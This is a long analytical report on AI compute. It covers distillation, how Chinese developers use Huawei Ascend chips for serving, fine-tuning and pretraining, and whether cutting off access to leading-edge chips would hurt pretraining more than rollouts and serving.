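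Its rollout system records every token as the student generates it, so an answer can resume after a chip fails or another job takes over the chips. Restarting interrupted answers would bias training toward short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. A developer whose older chips are unreliable, or whose chips are free only at certain hours, could use the same method.

### Where the teacher comes from

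The main limit of distillation is that someone must first train a better model. DeepSeek used 2,788,000 H800-hours to train V3 and another 147,000 to turn it into R1. Generating the answers and training the 32-billion-weight student on them took about 6,100, or 1/480 as many. That figure excludes the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done. Distillation therefore moves most of the demand for leading-edge chips to whoever trained the teacher.

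Thinking Machines Lab cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team in which on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and gave a better math score than 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distillation works only if the teacher offers abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. A developer that depends on other companies' models can catch up with little compute this way but will struggle to overtake them.

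A lab that can afford one large pretraining run can train its own teacher, then use it to produce many smaller models on weaker chips. DeepSeek's specialists show that the teacher need not be larger than the student, but it still needs a pretrained base and its own reinforcement learning. In an example from *Miles v0.1*, the teacher was a copy of the student after five steps of reinforcement learning. The student's answers became 56% shorter with no reliable change in accuracy. Shorter answers would greatly reduce the cost of serving the model, but the result doesn't show that a lab can build a stronger model without a stronger teacher.

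A lab can also generate synthetic data with its current model and keep only the answers that pass a check. The check supplies information that the model lacks, so the lab doesn't need a stronger teacher. About 600,000 of the answers in DeepSeek's dataset came from this process, and DeepSeek used the full set to train both R1 and the smaller students. IFP cites synthetic data as one reason that chips designed for running models, such as the H20, have become important for developing them.

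The chip time depends on how often the model succeeds:

Tokens to generate = tokens to keep ÷ share of answers that pass

If one answer in ten is correct, keeping 4 billion tokens means generating 40 billion, which would take 80 H20s about eight days at Ant's speed for R1. If only one in a thousand is correct, the same chips would need more than two years. Generating verified synthetic data is therefore a good use of H20s when the model already solves a fair share of the problems and a program can check the answers. For some problems, DeepSeek instead had V3 compare each answer with a known solution, which required running a second large model.

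## What Huawei's chips have been used for

Chinese developers who can't buy enough leading-edge Nvidia chips have turned to Huawei's Ascend chips. The workloads they moved first are probably the easiest to move to weaker chips. DeepSeek now serves users on Ascend, and a Shenzhen institute has fine-tuned one of the largest open models on it. But DeepSeek reportedly won't pretrain a flagship model on Ascend until 2027.

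The table shows how strong the evidence is for each of the main cases. Published measurements come with a method that others can check, company statements don't, and press reports usually rely on unnamed sources.

| Workload | Chips | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | Ascend 950 | DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash | company statement |
| Rollouts | A910X | small models, alongside H800s | published measurement |
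| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | Ascend 910C | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | published measurement |
| Pretraining | about 6,000 Ascend processors | Huawei's Pangu Ultra | company statement |
| Pretraining | over 50,000 Chinese chips of undisclosed make | Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | company statement |
| Pretraining | Ascend 950 | DeepSeek's V5, planned for 2027 | press report |

### Serving

In September 2025, DeepSeek still generated most of its tokens on Western chips, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic.

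TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for two hours of that traffic. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

DeepSeek had most of the 98,000-token input in its cache, so the Ascend chips didn't have to process all of it in 277 milliseconds, which would have required about 354,000 tokens per second for one request. The short wait is therefore weak evidence of how fast the chips handle prefill. The generation speed is better evidence that they can give users quick answers, but the cost per token also depends on how many chips DeepSeek used and how many users shared them.

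DeepSeek had prepared for this over several months. On September 30 it released Ascend support for six of its software packages, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the work as a trade, since Huawei needs a frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs more computing power than it can buy. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

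MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT, one of two versions of the 950, and that this matches rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that the chips are equally fast. M4 also moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives because the chips have too little high-bandwidth memory.

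Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a GB300 can serve 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens as a 950DT. If that is right, M4 could tie with its rivals only if it needed roughly a third as much work per token. Cunningham also estimates that the GB300 and 950DT use about the same energy per token, while the older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT.

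In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham, who examined the transcript, calculates that this many accelerators, serving mostly V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day in practice. He puts demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion. The allocation could therefore plausibly meet that demand, although both figures are estimates and the second excludes DeepSeek's free chatbot.

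Older Ascend servers can also run the smaller V4 model. According to *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a documentation page for the widely used serving program vLLM, an 8-bit version fits on one server with eight 64 GB chips. The weights take up about 284 GB of the server's 512 GB, leaving room for the KV cache.

### Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

The most detailed account of training on Ascend is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The institute retrained all 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips to work as one machine. Feng (2026) describes what appears to be the same project in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. She cites a Shenzhen government post that gave the cluster's size as at least 1,000 chips and named Huawei as a partner.

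The team first continued V4-Pro's pretraining, training it to predict more text, mostly about operations research (the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and routing). It then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four tests of operations research problems rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team did no reinforcement learning but plans to in future work.

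With publicly available training settings, the 910Cs reached only 11.67% MFU. The team profiled a training step in this initial setup and found that communication took 52.2% of the chips' working time.

| Communication | Share of device time |
|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 19.2% |
| Expert parallelism | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.2% |

Limited memory caused much of this traffic. Each 910C package contains two processors with 64 GB of memory each, and software treats them as separate devices. To make the model fit, the initial setup split each layer across four processors, which then had to keep exchanging partial results. DeepSeek had avoided this kind of splitting, called tensor parallelism, when it trained V3 on H800s.

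Memory also ruled out a variant of DualPipe, the pipeline software that DeepSeek used for V3. Each processor would have had to hold two portions of the model, and the processors were already using 52 to 55 GB. DualPipe mainly hides delays from traffic between experts, which were a small part of the problem here because the CloudMatrix384 has fast links.

The team made several changes:

- It split the attention layers across two processors instead of four and stopped splitting individual experts.
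- It divided the pipeline into smaller stages, so that processors spent less time waiting for one another.
- It moved the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory and loaded each piece while the processor was updating the previous one.
- It started work on the expert that every token uses while the processors were still working out where to send tokens for the others.
- It rewrote many of the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip.

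The kernels differed greatly in how well they used the hardware. The main expert multiplications kept the matrix units busy about 95% of the time. The backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 16.9% of all computing time, but the vector units were calculating for less than a tenth of that pass. Most of the pass was spent moving data and working out where to find it.

Neighboring tokens use almost the same entries from the compressed cache, but the original kernel fetched them again for each token. An AI agent that the team built to optimize kernels rewrote this one to handle several tokens together, which made it 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. Other parts of the model ran as long chains of small operations, each saving its result to memory for the next to read. Merging these chains into single kernels made those parts 1.9 to 8.9 times as fast.

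Together, the changes raised MFU to 34.22%, 2.93 times the starting level. Each 910C package has a peak of 752 TFLOPS, so it performed about 257 TFLOPS of useful computation. The H800s that trained V3 each performed 342 TFLOPS, or 35% of their peak. The two projects may have counted operations somewhat differently, but well-tuned software evidently used about the same share of each chip's peak.

These results are more informative about pretraining than about reinforcement learning, because continued pretraining uses the same kind of training step as pretraining. At the final efficiency, 10,000 910Cs could do all of V4-Pro's pretraining in about 44 days. At the initial efficiency they would take 128 days, and 10,000 H100s at 40% MFU would take 28 days.

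The 44-day estimate assumes that the 910Cs could stay that efficient for weeks on a much larger cluster. The team tested stability in a far smaller run, fine-tuning V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 processors (64 packages) without skipping a step or producing invalid numbers. That run covered at most 840 million tokens, about 1/38,000 of Flash's pretraining data.

Tests of reinforcement learning on Huawei chips have focused on rollouts, and Li, Nie and colleagues ran the policy updates on Nvidia H800s. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's software for overlapping expert traffic with computation sped up rollouts and other small-batch work by up to 1.96 times, but DeepSeek doesn't give separate results for Nvidia and Ascend chips.

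### Pretraining on Chinese chips

Huawei has pretrained its own Pangu models on Ascend. Cunningham cites the company's figure of 30% MFU for Pangu Ultra on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors, which is close to what the Shenzhen team achieved. Huawei makes the chips and writes their basic software, so an outside developer might do worse.

The largest reported training run on Chinese chips is Meituan's. The delivery company said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses an average of 48 billion of them per token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the six-operations formula, training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than V4-Pro's pretraining.

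Meituan designed both the model and the cluster around the weaknesses of its chips. It divided the work in six different ways and grouped up to 48 machines into units with fast internal links, which it says raised training speed by about 30%. It also reports that no training failure forced the run to go back to an earlier saved copy. Cunningham considers the account technically feasible but notes that Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took, how often chips failed or what MFU it reached.

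Meituan hasn't named the chip either, but it said that each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham infers that Meituan used Huawei's 64 GB Ascend 910B or something similar, and rules out the 910C because it has 128 GB. Ruling out the 910C is doubtful, since Meituan may have counted its two 64 GB processors separately, as the Shenzhen team did. Another Chinese company could also have made the chips. LongCat is therefore good evidence that Chinese hardware can support a large pretraining run, but weaker evidence that Ascend chips in particular can.

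Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on the whole cluster. H100s at 40% MFU would need about 290,000 accelerator-days for the same number of operations, not counting downtime. In outside tests, the finished model scores close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but below the leading models.

DeepSeek's own attempt to train on Ascend seems to have gone badly in 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed training of the company's next model. Faulty hardware, missing software or a shortage of chips could each have caused a delay, so the report doesn't show that Ascend couldn't do the job.

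DeepSeek reportedly plans to try training on Huawei chips again, with its V5 model. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) cites the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, which attributes the plan to several industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware.

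V5's size isn't public, but Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pretrain a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and failures. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. He assumes Kimi K3 took about twice as much computation as LongCat.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4?

Accounts of how V4 was trained conflict, partly because "training" can mean anything from pretraining to a short round of fine-tuning. When DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026, the headline of Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) described V4 as "built on Chinese chips", but the article says only that Huawei acknowledged its processors had played a role in training. It adds that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. Cunningham notes that Huawei didn't specify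 which stage of training used Ascend.

Several clues suggest that DeepSeek pretrained the model on Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how DeepSeek made the backward pass of attention reproducible by giving each "SM" its own buffer. SM is Nvidia's term for the processor blocks in its GPUs. DeepSeek also checked its kernels against versions written by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The expert software it published with the model was for CUDA, and the Ascend counterpart came five months later.

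The timing also makes pretraining on Ascend less likely. Cunningham says DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the 950 series supports and the 910C doesn't. The 950DT wasn't due until late 2026, months after the V4 preview. The November reports about V5 say Ascend had mainly run finished DeepSeek models until then, which would be odd if DeepSeek had already pretrained V4 on it.

Huawei's statement could still be true, since Ascend chips could have done some of the fine-tuning, rollouts or data generation. Most likely, Nvidia chips did most or all of V4's pretraining and Ascend chips did an unknown share of the later work. The fact that V4 runs well on Ascend doesn't establish which chips trained it. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a commentary on the release, makes the same point and adds that V4 doesn't prove Huawei can replace Nvidia for frontier training.

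### Hardware, software or supply?

Hardware probably explains most of the order in which workloads have moved to Ascend. The next table gives Cunningham's estimates of how many Ascend 950DTs would match one GB300.

| Measure | 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Serving | 2.9–3.3 |
| Arithmetic speed in the same number format | about 5 |
| Large-scale training | 8–10 |

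A lab that owns both chips would therefore use Ascend for serving first. Three 950DTs can replace one GB300 in serving, but replacing one in training takes eight to ten. This order would make sense even if Ascend could do both jobs reliably, so the fact that pretraining moved to Ascend late doesn't prove that the chips can't handle it. Cunningham says DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

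Arithmetic speed accounts for a factor of five in the training gap. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 comes from communication, failures and recovery, which better software could reduce. Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, doesn't help much with 16-bit training because it is slightly slower than the 910C in that format. Its advantages are native FP8 and faster memory, and the faster memory mainly benefits serving.

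Immature software has made every workload slower to move to Huawei's chips. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its training speed on the same chips. AMD's chips had a similar problem with V4-Pro, according to Shan and colleagues. On the day V4-Pro was released, AMD's MI355X gave each user only one or two tokens per second, while Nvidia's chips worked well immediately. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days, mostly by replacing generic code with kernels written for the chip.

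This problem is worse for training than for serving because training also needs kernels for the backward pass, one of which was the slowest kernel the Shenzhen team found. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) says developers had tuned most serving software for CUDA, so Ascend users spent a long time adapting it. Shan and Patel now call Huawei's software mature, whereas AI Proem, in its commentary on V4, denied that the software had caught up with CUDA. The Shenzhen results support a middle view, that good performance is possible but outside developers still had to do a lot of the work themselves in 2026.

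Short supply makes the choice between workloads harder. It is caused partly by US controls on high-bandwidth memory and partly by defects. *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, in The Decoder, cites a 2025 SemiAnalysis projection that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Shan and Patel found that only a fraction of the 950's processor dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells many weaker versions and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. A buyer may therefore struggle to get thousands of identical chips, which matters most for pretraining because the slowest chip holds up all the others.

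DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 accelerators may be too small to both train models and serve users. If the accelerators were 910Cs running at the Shenzhen team's efficiency, they could pretrain a model of V4-Pro's size in about 27 days. But according to Cunningham, the final run may be a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model, so the whole program could occupy the accelerators for four and a half months or more. DeepSeek would then need other chips to serve its users. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. The cluster would draw more than 40 times the 23 MW that Cunningham estimates for the current allocation, and would let DeepSeek train and serve models on Ascend at the same time.

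## Would losing leading-edge chips hurt pretraining most?

The claim that a cutoff would hurt pretraining most depends on four premises:

1. Larger pretraining runs need leading-edge chips in one linked cluster.
2. Rollouts and serving lose little on other chips.
3. Post-training and inference can keep improving models without larger pretrained ones underneath.
4. Enough chips remain in total to do that work.

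### Do larger runs need leading-edge chips?

Developers have already pretrained large models without leading-edge chips. DeepSeek used H800s for V3, and Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips for LongCat-2.0. Both runs were small by American standards, so a better test is the earlier hypothetical frontier run of 200,000 H100s for 90 days. Completing that run in the same time would take about 1.34 million H20s at equal MFU, or about 308,000 Ascend 910Cs at the efficiency the Shenzhen team reached.

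China has that many 910Cs, but they are scattered. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. They also examined Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used sales records to infer which chips it probably holds. They estimated that it has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

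Horinger would need about 220 days for the hypothetical run, or 130 to 500 days across that interval. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and could finish in 16 days.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 connects five times as many accelerators as a comparable Nvidia system, each about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, according to SemiAnalysis. The company has since announced clusters of 15,488 chips. But in September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei couldn't meet demand even in China.

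The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A frontier pretraining run needs hundreds of thousands of linked accelerators, and it needs fewer if they are leading-edge chips. A developer with worse chips can compensate by using more of them, if it can get enough.

### Do rollouts and serving lose little?

Policy analyst Venkat Somala argued that it would in *Ban the H20*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. According to Somala, GPUs use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens and 30–50% in training. Every two years, arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. Somala concluded that a GPU one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance.

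Yang and colleagues measured the same 10% on H100s, but the 60–70% figure looks too high for large-scale serving. In LMSYS's tests of DeepSeek models, an H100 generated only 21% as many output tokens as a GB200. Part of that gap came from FP4 weights and a fast link across 72 chips, but older chips lack both FP4 arithmetic and such a link.

Newer chips also seem to be improving faster at serving than at plain arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier. A developer cut off from new chips would miss that gain, so a comparison of TFLOPS would understate how much serving capacity it would lose.

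Rollouts and serving can be split into independent pieces. Somala cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many of China's "10,000-GPU clusters" are separate groups of chips in different places. Such clusters are useless for pretraining a large model, but they can still serve users or generate rollouts. Reinforcement learning also needs some strong chips for the policy updates.

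### Can post-training carry progress alone?

Until 2023, developers improved models mainly by training larger ones on more data. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning and longer reasoning then gave them another way to improve models. This can take much less compute than pretraining. For example, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% of the chip time it had used to train V3.

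Somala describes how the gains could compound. A reasoning model writes worked solutions, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them. Reinforcement learning on the improved base then produces a stronger reasoning model, which writes better solutions. Agents that do AI research could speed this up, although Somala notes that the experiments the agents propose would also need training compute.

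It's unclear how far a developer can keep improving the same pretrained model. In the INTELLECT-2 and BRORL runs, extra reinforcement learning brought only small gains to models that had already had a lot of it. Those models were small, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

Developers' choices are better evidence. DeepSeek had R1's methods well before it released V4, yet it used about three times as much computation to pretrain V4-Pro as it had for V3. Meituan pretrained a model of similar size on chips that made pretraining difficult. DeepSeek reportedly plans to pretrain V5 on Huawei's chips next year, despite its earlier trouble with them. It would be odd for these companies to pay for such large pretraining runs if more post-training on an old base model worked as well.

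A defender of the premise can accept all this and reply that a developer still needs new base models, even if they take no more computing power to train than the old ones. RAND cites a trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over 12 years. If that trend continued, a lab that used 10²⁵ operations to train each new model would, after two years, get performance that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

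A compute-poor lab's rivals would use better methods too, and on more chips. Heim and Huang, writing about DeepSeek for ChinaTalk in January 2025, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. Smaller developers get access to abilities that used to be too expensive for them, and developers with large clusters get more powerful models from the same hardware. A compute-poor lab can therefore keep improving and still not catch up.

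A rough calculation shows how long the delay might be. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With a tenth of a rival's computing power, a lab needs a tenfold gain to match the rival's current model:

Delay = time for (efficiency gain × growth of the lab's own fleet) to reach 10

With the eight-month halving and a fleet of fixed size, that takes about 27 months. If the lab's fleet also grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 14 months.

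The reported delay is shorter. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) put it at up to nine months. The difference could mean that post-training makes up for some missing pretraining, which would support the premise. It could also mean that Chinese labs have gained from distilling American models. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation, alongside export controls, among the threats to those labs. If distillation explains most of the difference, a lab cut off from leading-edge chips is relying on another lab's pretraining, and the premise fails for labs at the frontier.

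The trend may also slow for a lab with few chips. RAND argues that scarcity limits how many experiments a lab can run, and labs find more efficient methods through experiments. DeepSeek did its early work on a cluster of 10,000 A100s that it had bought before the export controls, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still saw the company as behind on efficiency. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power for the same results and twice the data, which together meant four times the compute.

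Post-training and longer reasoning also use more chips. If a model improves by writing answers four times as long, each request takes at least four times as much decoding. Improving models this way therefore makes it harder to get enough chips overall.

### How much of a fleet does a pretraining run take?

Lennart Heim, a researcher who led RAND's work on computing power, thinks scarcity hurts deployment first. He and Huang write that export controls cannot easily stop an individual training run but can more easily constrain a whole country's AI industry, including how many users it can serve and how much synthetic data it can generate. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim said that controls should have little immediate effect on models trained on around 20,000 chips. He thought the main question was whether Chinese companies could serve such models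 at scale.

The reasoning is that a pretraining run uses chips for weeks, while serving and rollouts use them all year. Pretraining V4-Pro on 10,000 H100s would take 28 days, or 280,000 chip-days. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so the run would use 0.8% of them.

The share grows quickly with the size of the run. No leading American lab has published the size of its 2026 training runs, so the next table adds the hypothetical run on 200,000 H100s and a run that uses all of Colossus 2 for 90 days as stand-ins. The table assumes the same MFU for every run.

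| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | V4-Pro's pretraining | 200,000 H100s for 90 days | Colossus 2 for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.8% of a year | 49% | 280% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 5% | 28% |
| 2,500,000 | 0.03% | 2% | 11% |

The smallest fleet is slightly larger than Horinger. The middle one is close to everything sold by Huawei, whose 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs come to about 917,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed. The largest is a guess at the size of a leading American lab's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites a total of 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Multiplying the two gives 2 to 3 million, which is very approximate because the figures are for different dates.

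Heim's argument works even at frontier scale for a lab with millions of H100-equivalents. It fails for a lab with 100,000, which couldn't use its chips for anything else for half a year if it did one such run. Heim and Huang acknowledge that the controls will significantly affect Chinese frontier development if next-generation models require 100,000 chips for training.

Pretraining also needs more computation than the final run alone. If the whole development program takes five times as much as the final run, in line with Cunningham's estimate, V4-Pro's program would use about 4% of the smallest fleet's annual capacity, and the 200,000-chip model's program would use a quarter of the middle fleet's. Many of the other experiments are smaller pretraining runs, which can use weaker or separate clusters.

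Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. If V4-Flash handled them all at two operations per active weight per token, a year of serving would take between 2.8 × 10²⁵ and 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or three to ten times as many as V4-Pro's pretraining. Cached input would lower the total considerably, but each operation in decoding takes more chip time than one in pretraining.

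Labs also can't always move chips from serving users to pretraining. The clusters that serve users may be too small or too far apart for a training run, and some belong to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company hosts a developer's model, the developer may not control that capacity and so can't move it to research. A lab with access to a million chips may therefore be able to link far fewer for a 90-day training run.

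Rented chips make even the size of China's fleet uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The upper bound is about ten times the total in the estimate of Huawei's sales. If the true figure is near the upper bound, the rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 matters more to Chinese developers than the limits on any chip they can import.

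### How labs divide their computing power

Heim and Huang say AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on deployment. Anthropic's share was lower in 2025, at about 40%, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch cites reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and derives $2.7 billion for inference from its revenue and gross margin. The figures come from projections in December, so the final numbers may differ slightly.

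Neither source reports how much went to pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and found that final runs were a small share of research compute at all three. If final runs were a fifth of Anthropic's research compute, they would have taken 12% of its total compute. Research also tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because experiments fail, need debugging and sometimes can't start until others finish, so the final run's share of useful operations is somewhat higher than its share of spending.

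These accounts don't separate rollouts from other research, although rollouts run well on the same chips as serving. The share of a lab's work that could move to H20-class chips is therefore larger than the 40% that Anthropic spent on inference, but the public figures don't show how much larger.

A general shortage can't fall mainly on pretraining, because pretraining doesn't use enough of the chips. If pretraining takes 12% of a fleet and the fleet shrinks by a third, a lab that fully protects its final run would have to cut everything else by 38%. Even if the lab stopped pretraining altogether, it would still have to cut other work by 24%.

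### Where shortages have appeared

Users have noticed shortages in serving, which supports Heim's prediction. According to the Asia Society, demand overwhelmed Zhipu's servers after it released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, and the company had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the previous daily number. The Asia Society also says that DeepSeek regularly reports periods of degraded service.

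Sign-up limits and full servers are weaker evidence about which workload a shortage damages most. A company can turn away some users and readmit them later. It can't easily pause a training run that needs the whole cluster, and a smaller run produces a worse model for as long as the company uses it. Zhipu may have limited sign-ups to protect its training. Outsiders would see full servers in that case too, but they wouldn't see that a company had given up training a model.

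American companies have also run short of compute, although they can buy the newest chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that the largest US cloud providers cite a lack of AI compute as a significant limit on meeting demand. Full servers therefore reflect fast-growing demand as well as export controls.

Some writers argue that efficiency can make up for missing chips. Somala calculated in early 2025 that with a 15th of the hardware and a 30-fold advantage in efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. He based the 30-fold figure on the price of DeepSeek's R1, which was about 27 times lower than that of OpenAI's o1. But prices include profit, and RAND noted that DeepSeek's margins might be thin and that Google hadn't yet published prices for its own reasoning models. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American labs can adopt them.

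### The dispute over H20 sales

In the 2025 argument over the H20, almost everyone involved agreed that the chip was good at inference and poor at pretraining, but they disagreed about how much inference contributes to better models.

The critics said inference had become central to frontier development. IFP argued that US rules dated from a time when it was a small part of that work, and that developers now used it to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. IFP wanted the government to limit memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic performance, or to control every data-center chip packaged with restricted memory. Somala added that older chips remain useful for inference longer than for training, so each year's delay in restricting them would affect China's capacity for longer.

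Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, also opposed the sales, but for a different reason. He thought the chips would let China serve more users and run more agents at once, and so get more economic value from the models it already had, even if they didn't help it build better ones.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht conceded that the H20 could improve existing models but argued that a country with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model. Nvidia argued that restrictions would speed up China's own chip development. Hausenloy replied that China would develop its chips as fast as it could anyway.

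The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order matched about 195,000 H100s in peak arithmetic speed, but 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. People who think pretraining drives progress could therefore see the sale as modest, while those who think inference does could see it as enormous.

Later measurements support parts of both positions. Leicht was right that H20s alone are a poor basis for a frontier model, since matching the hypothetical run would take more than the whole order. But Chinese developers also had H800s, which they could use for policy updates while using H20s for rollouts. Yan and colleagues found that such a mixture did much better than either chip alone at the same cost, which supports IFP's claim that the H20 could help develop models.

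IFP overstated the H20's advantage by saying without qualification that it was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which can be true only for small batches. The H800 far outperformed the H20 on DeepSeek's own models, so the H20 was less useful to DeepSeek, the company that worried American policymakers most.

Another objection concerns factory capacity more than any workload. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 took up capacity that could have produced an H100 or B200 for an American customer. IFP later made the same case about the H200, estimating that 250,000 chips made for China had diverted capacity from the United States. A report from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports the underlying claim, finding that chip production had begun to limit the growth of AI computing.

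The H200 gave the critics a simpler case because it is good at both kinds of work. Supporters of renewed H20 and H200 sales usually argued that the sales were harmless because the chips were a generation behind. The Asia Society disagreed, arguing that Chinese companies don't need the newest chips to serve users worldwide. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Hsu defended the decision, writing that denying individual chips mattered less strategically than it once did, and that data centers, power and speed of deployment would matter more.

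Beijing's import limits complicated both arguments. According to AI Central, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. By then, permission to buy American chips had done little to slow China's own chipmakers or to give its developers more computing power.

### Power and wear

A developer that can't replace its chips pays more for electricity than its rivals and gradually loses chips to failure. The power cost depends on the workload. The next table uses the chips' rated power and peak specifications and leaves out servers and cooling.

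| Chip | Power to match one H100's arithmetic | Power to match one H100's memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2.4 kW | 1.1 kW |
| A100 | 1.3 kW | 0.66 kW |
| H100 | 0.70 kW | 0.70 kW |
| B200 | 0.44 kW | 0.42 kW |

A100s use about 80% more power than H100s to do the same work when arithmetic is the limit, but slightly less for small-batch decoding. This is some of the best evidence that older chips keep their value longer for generating tokens than for training. It doesn't apply to V100s, which use more power than H100s for both kinds of work.

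Where power is limited, the forgone training is a larger loss than the electricity bill. A data center that replaced its A100s with B200s could do almost three times as much training on the same power. A cutoff would prevent this upgrade, so the operator could grow only by building more power plants and data centers, and only if it could find chips to fill them.

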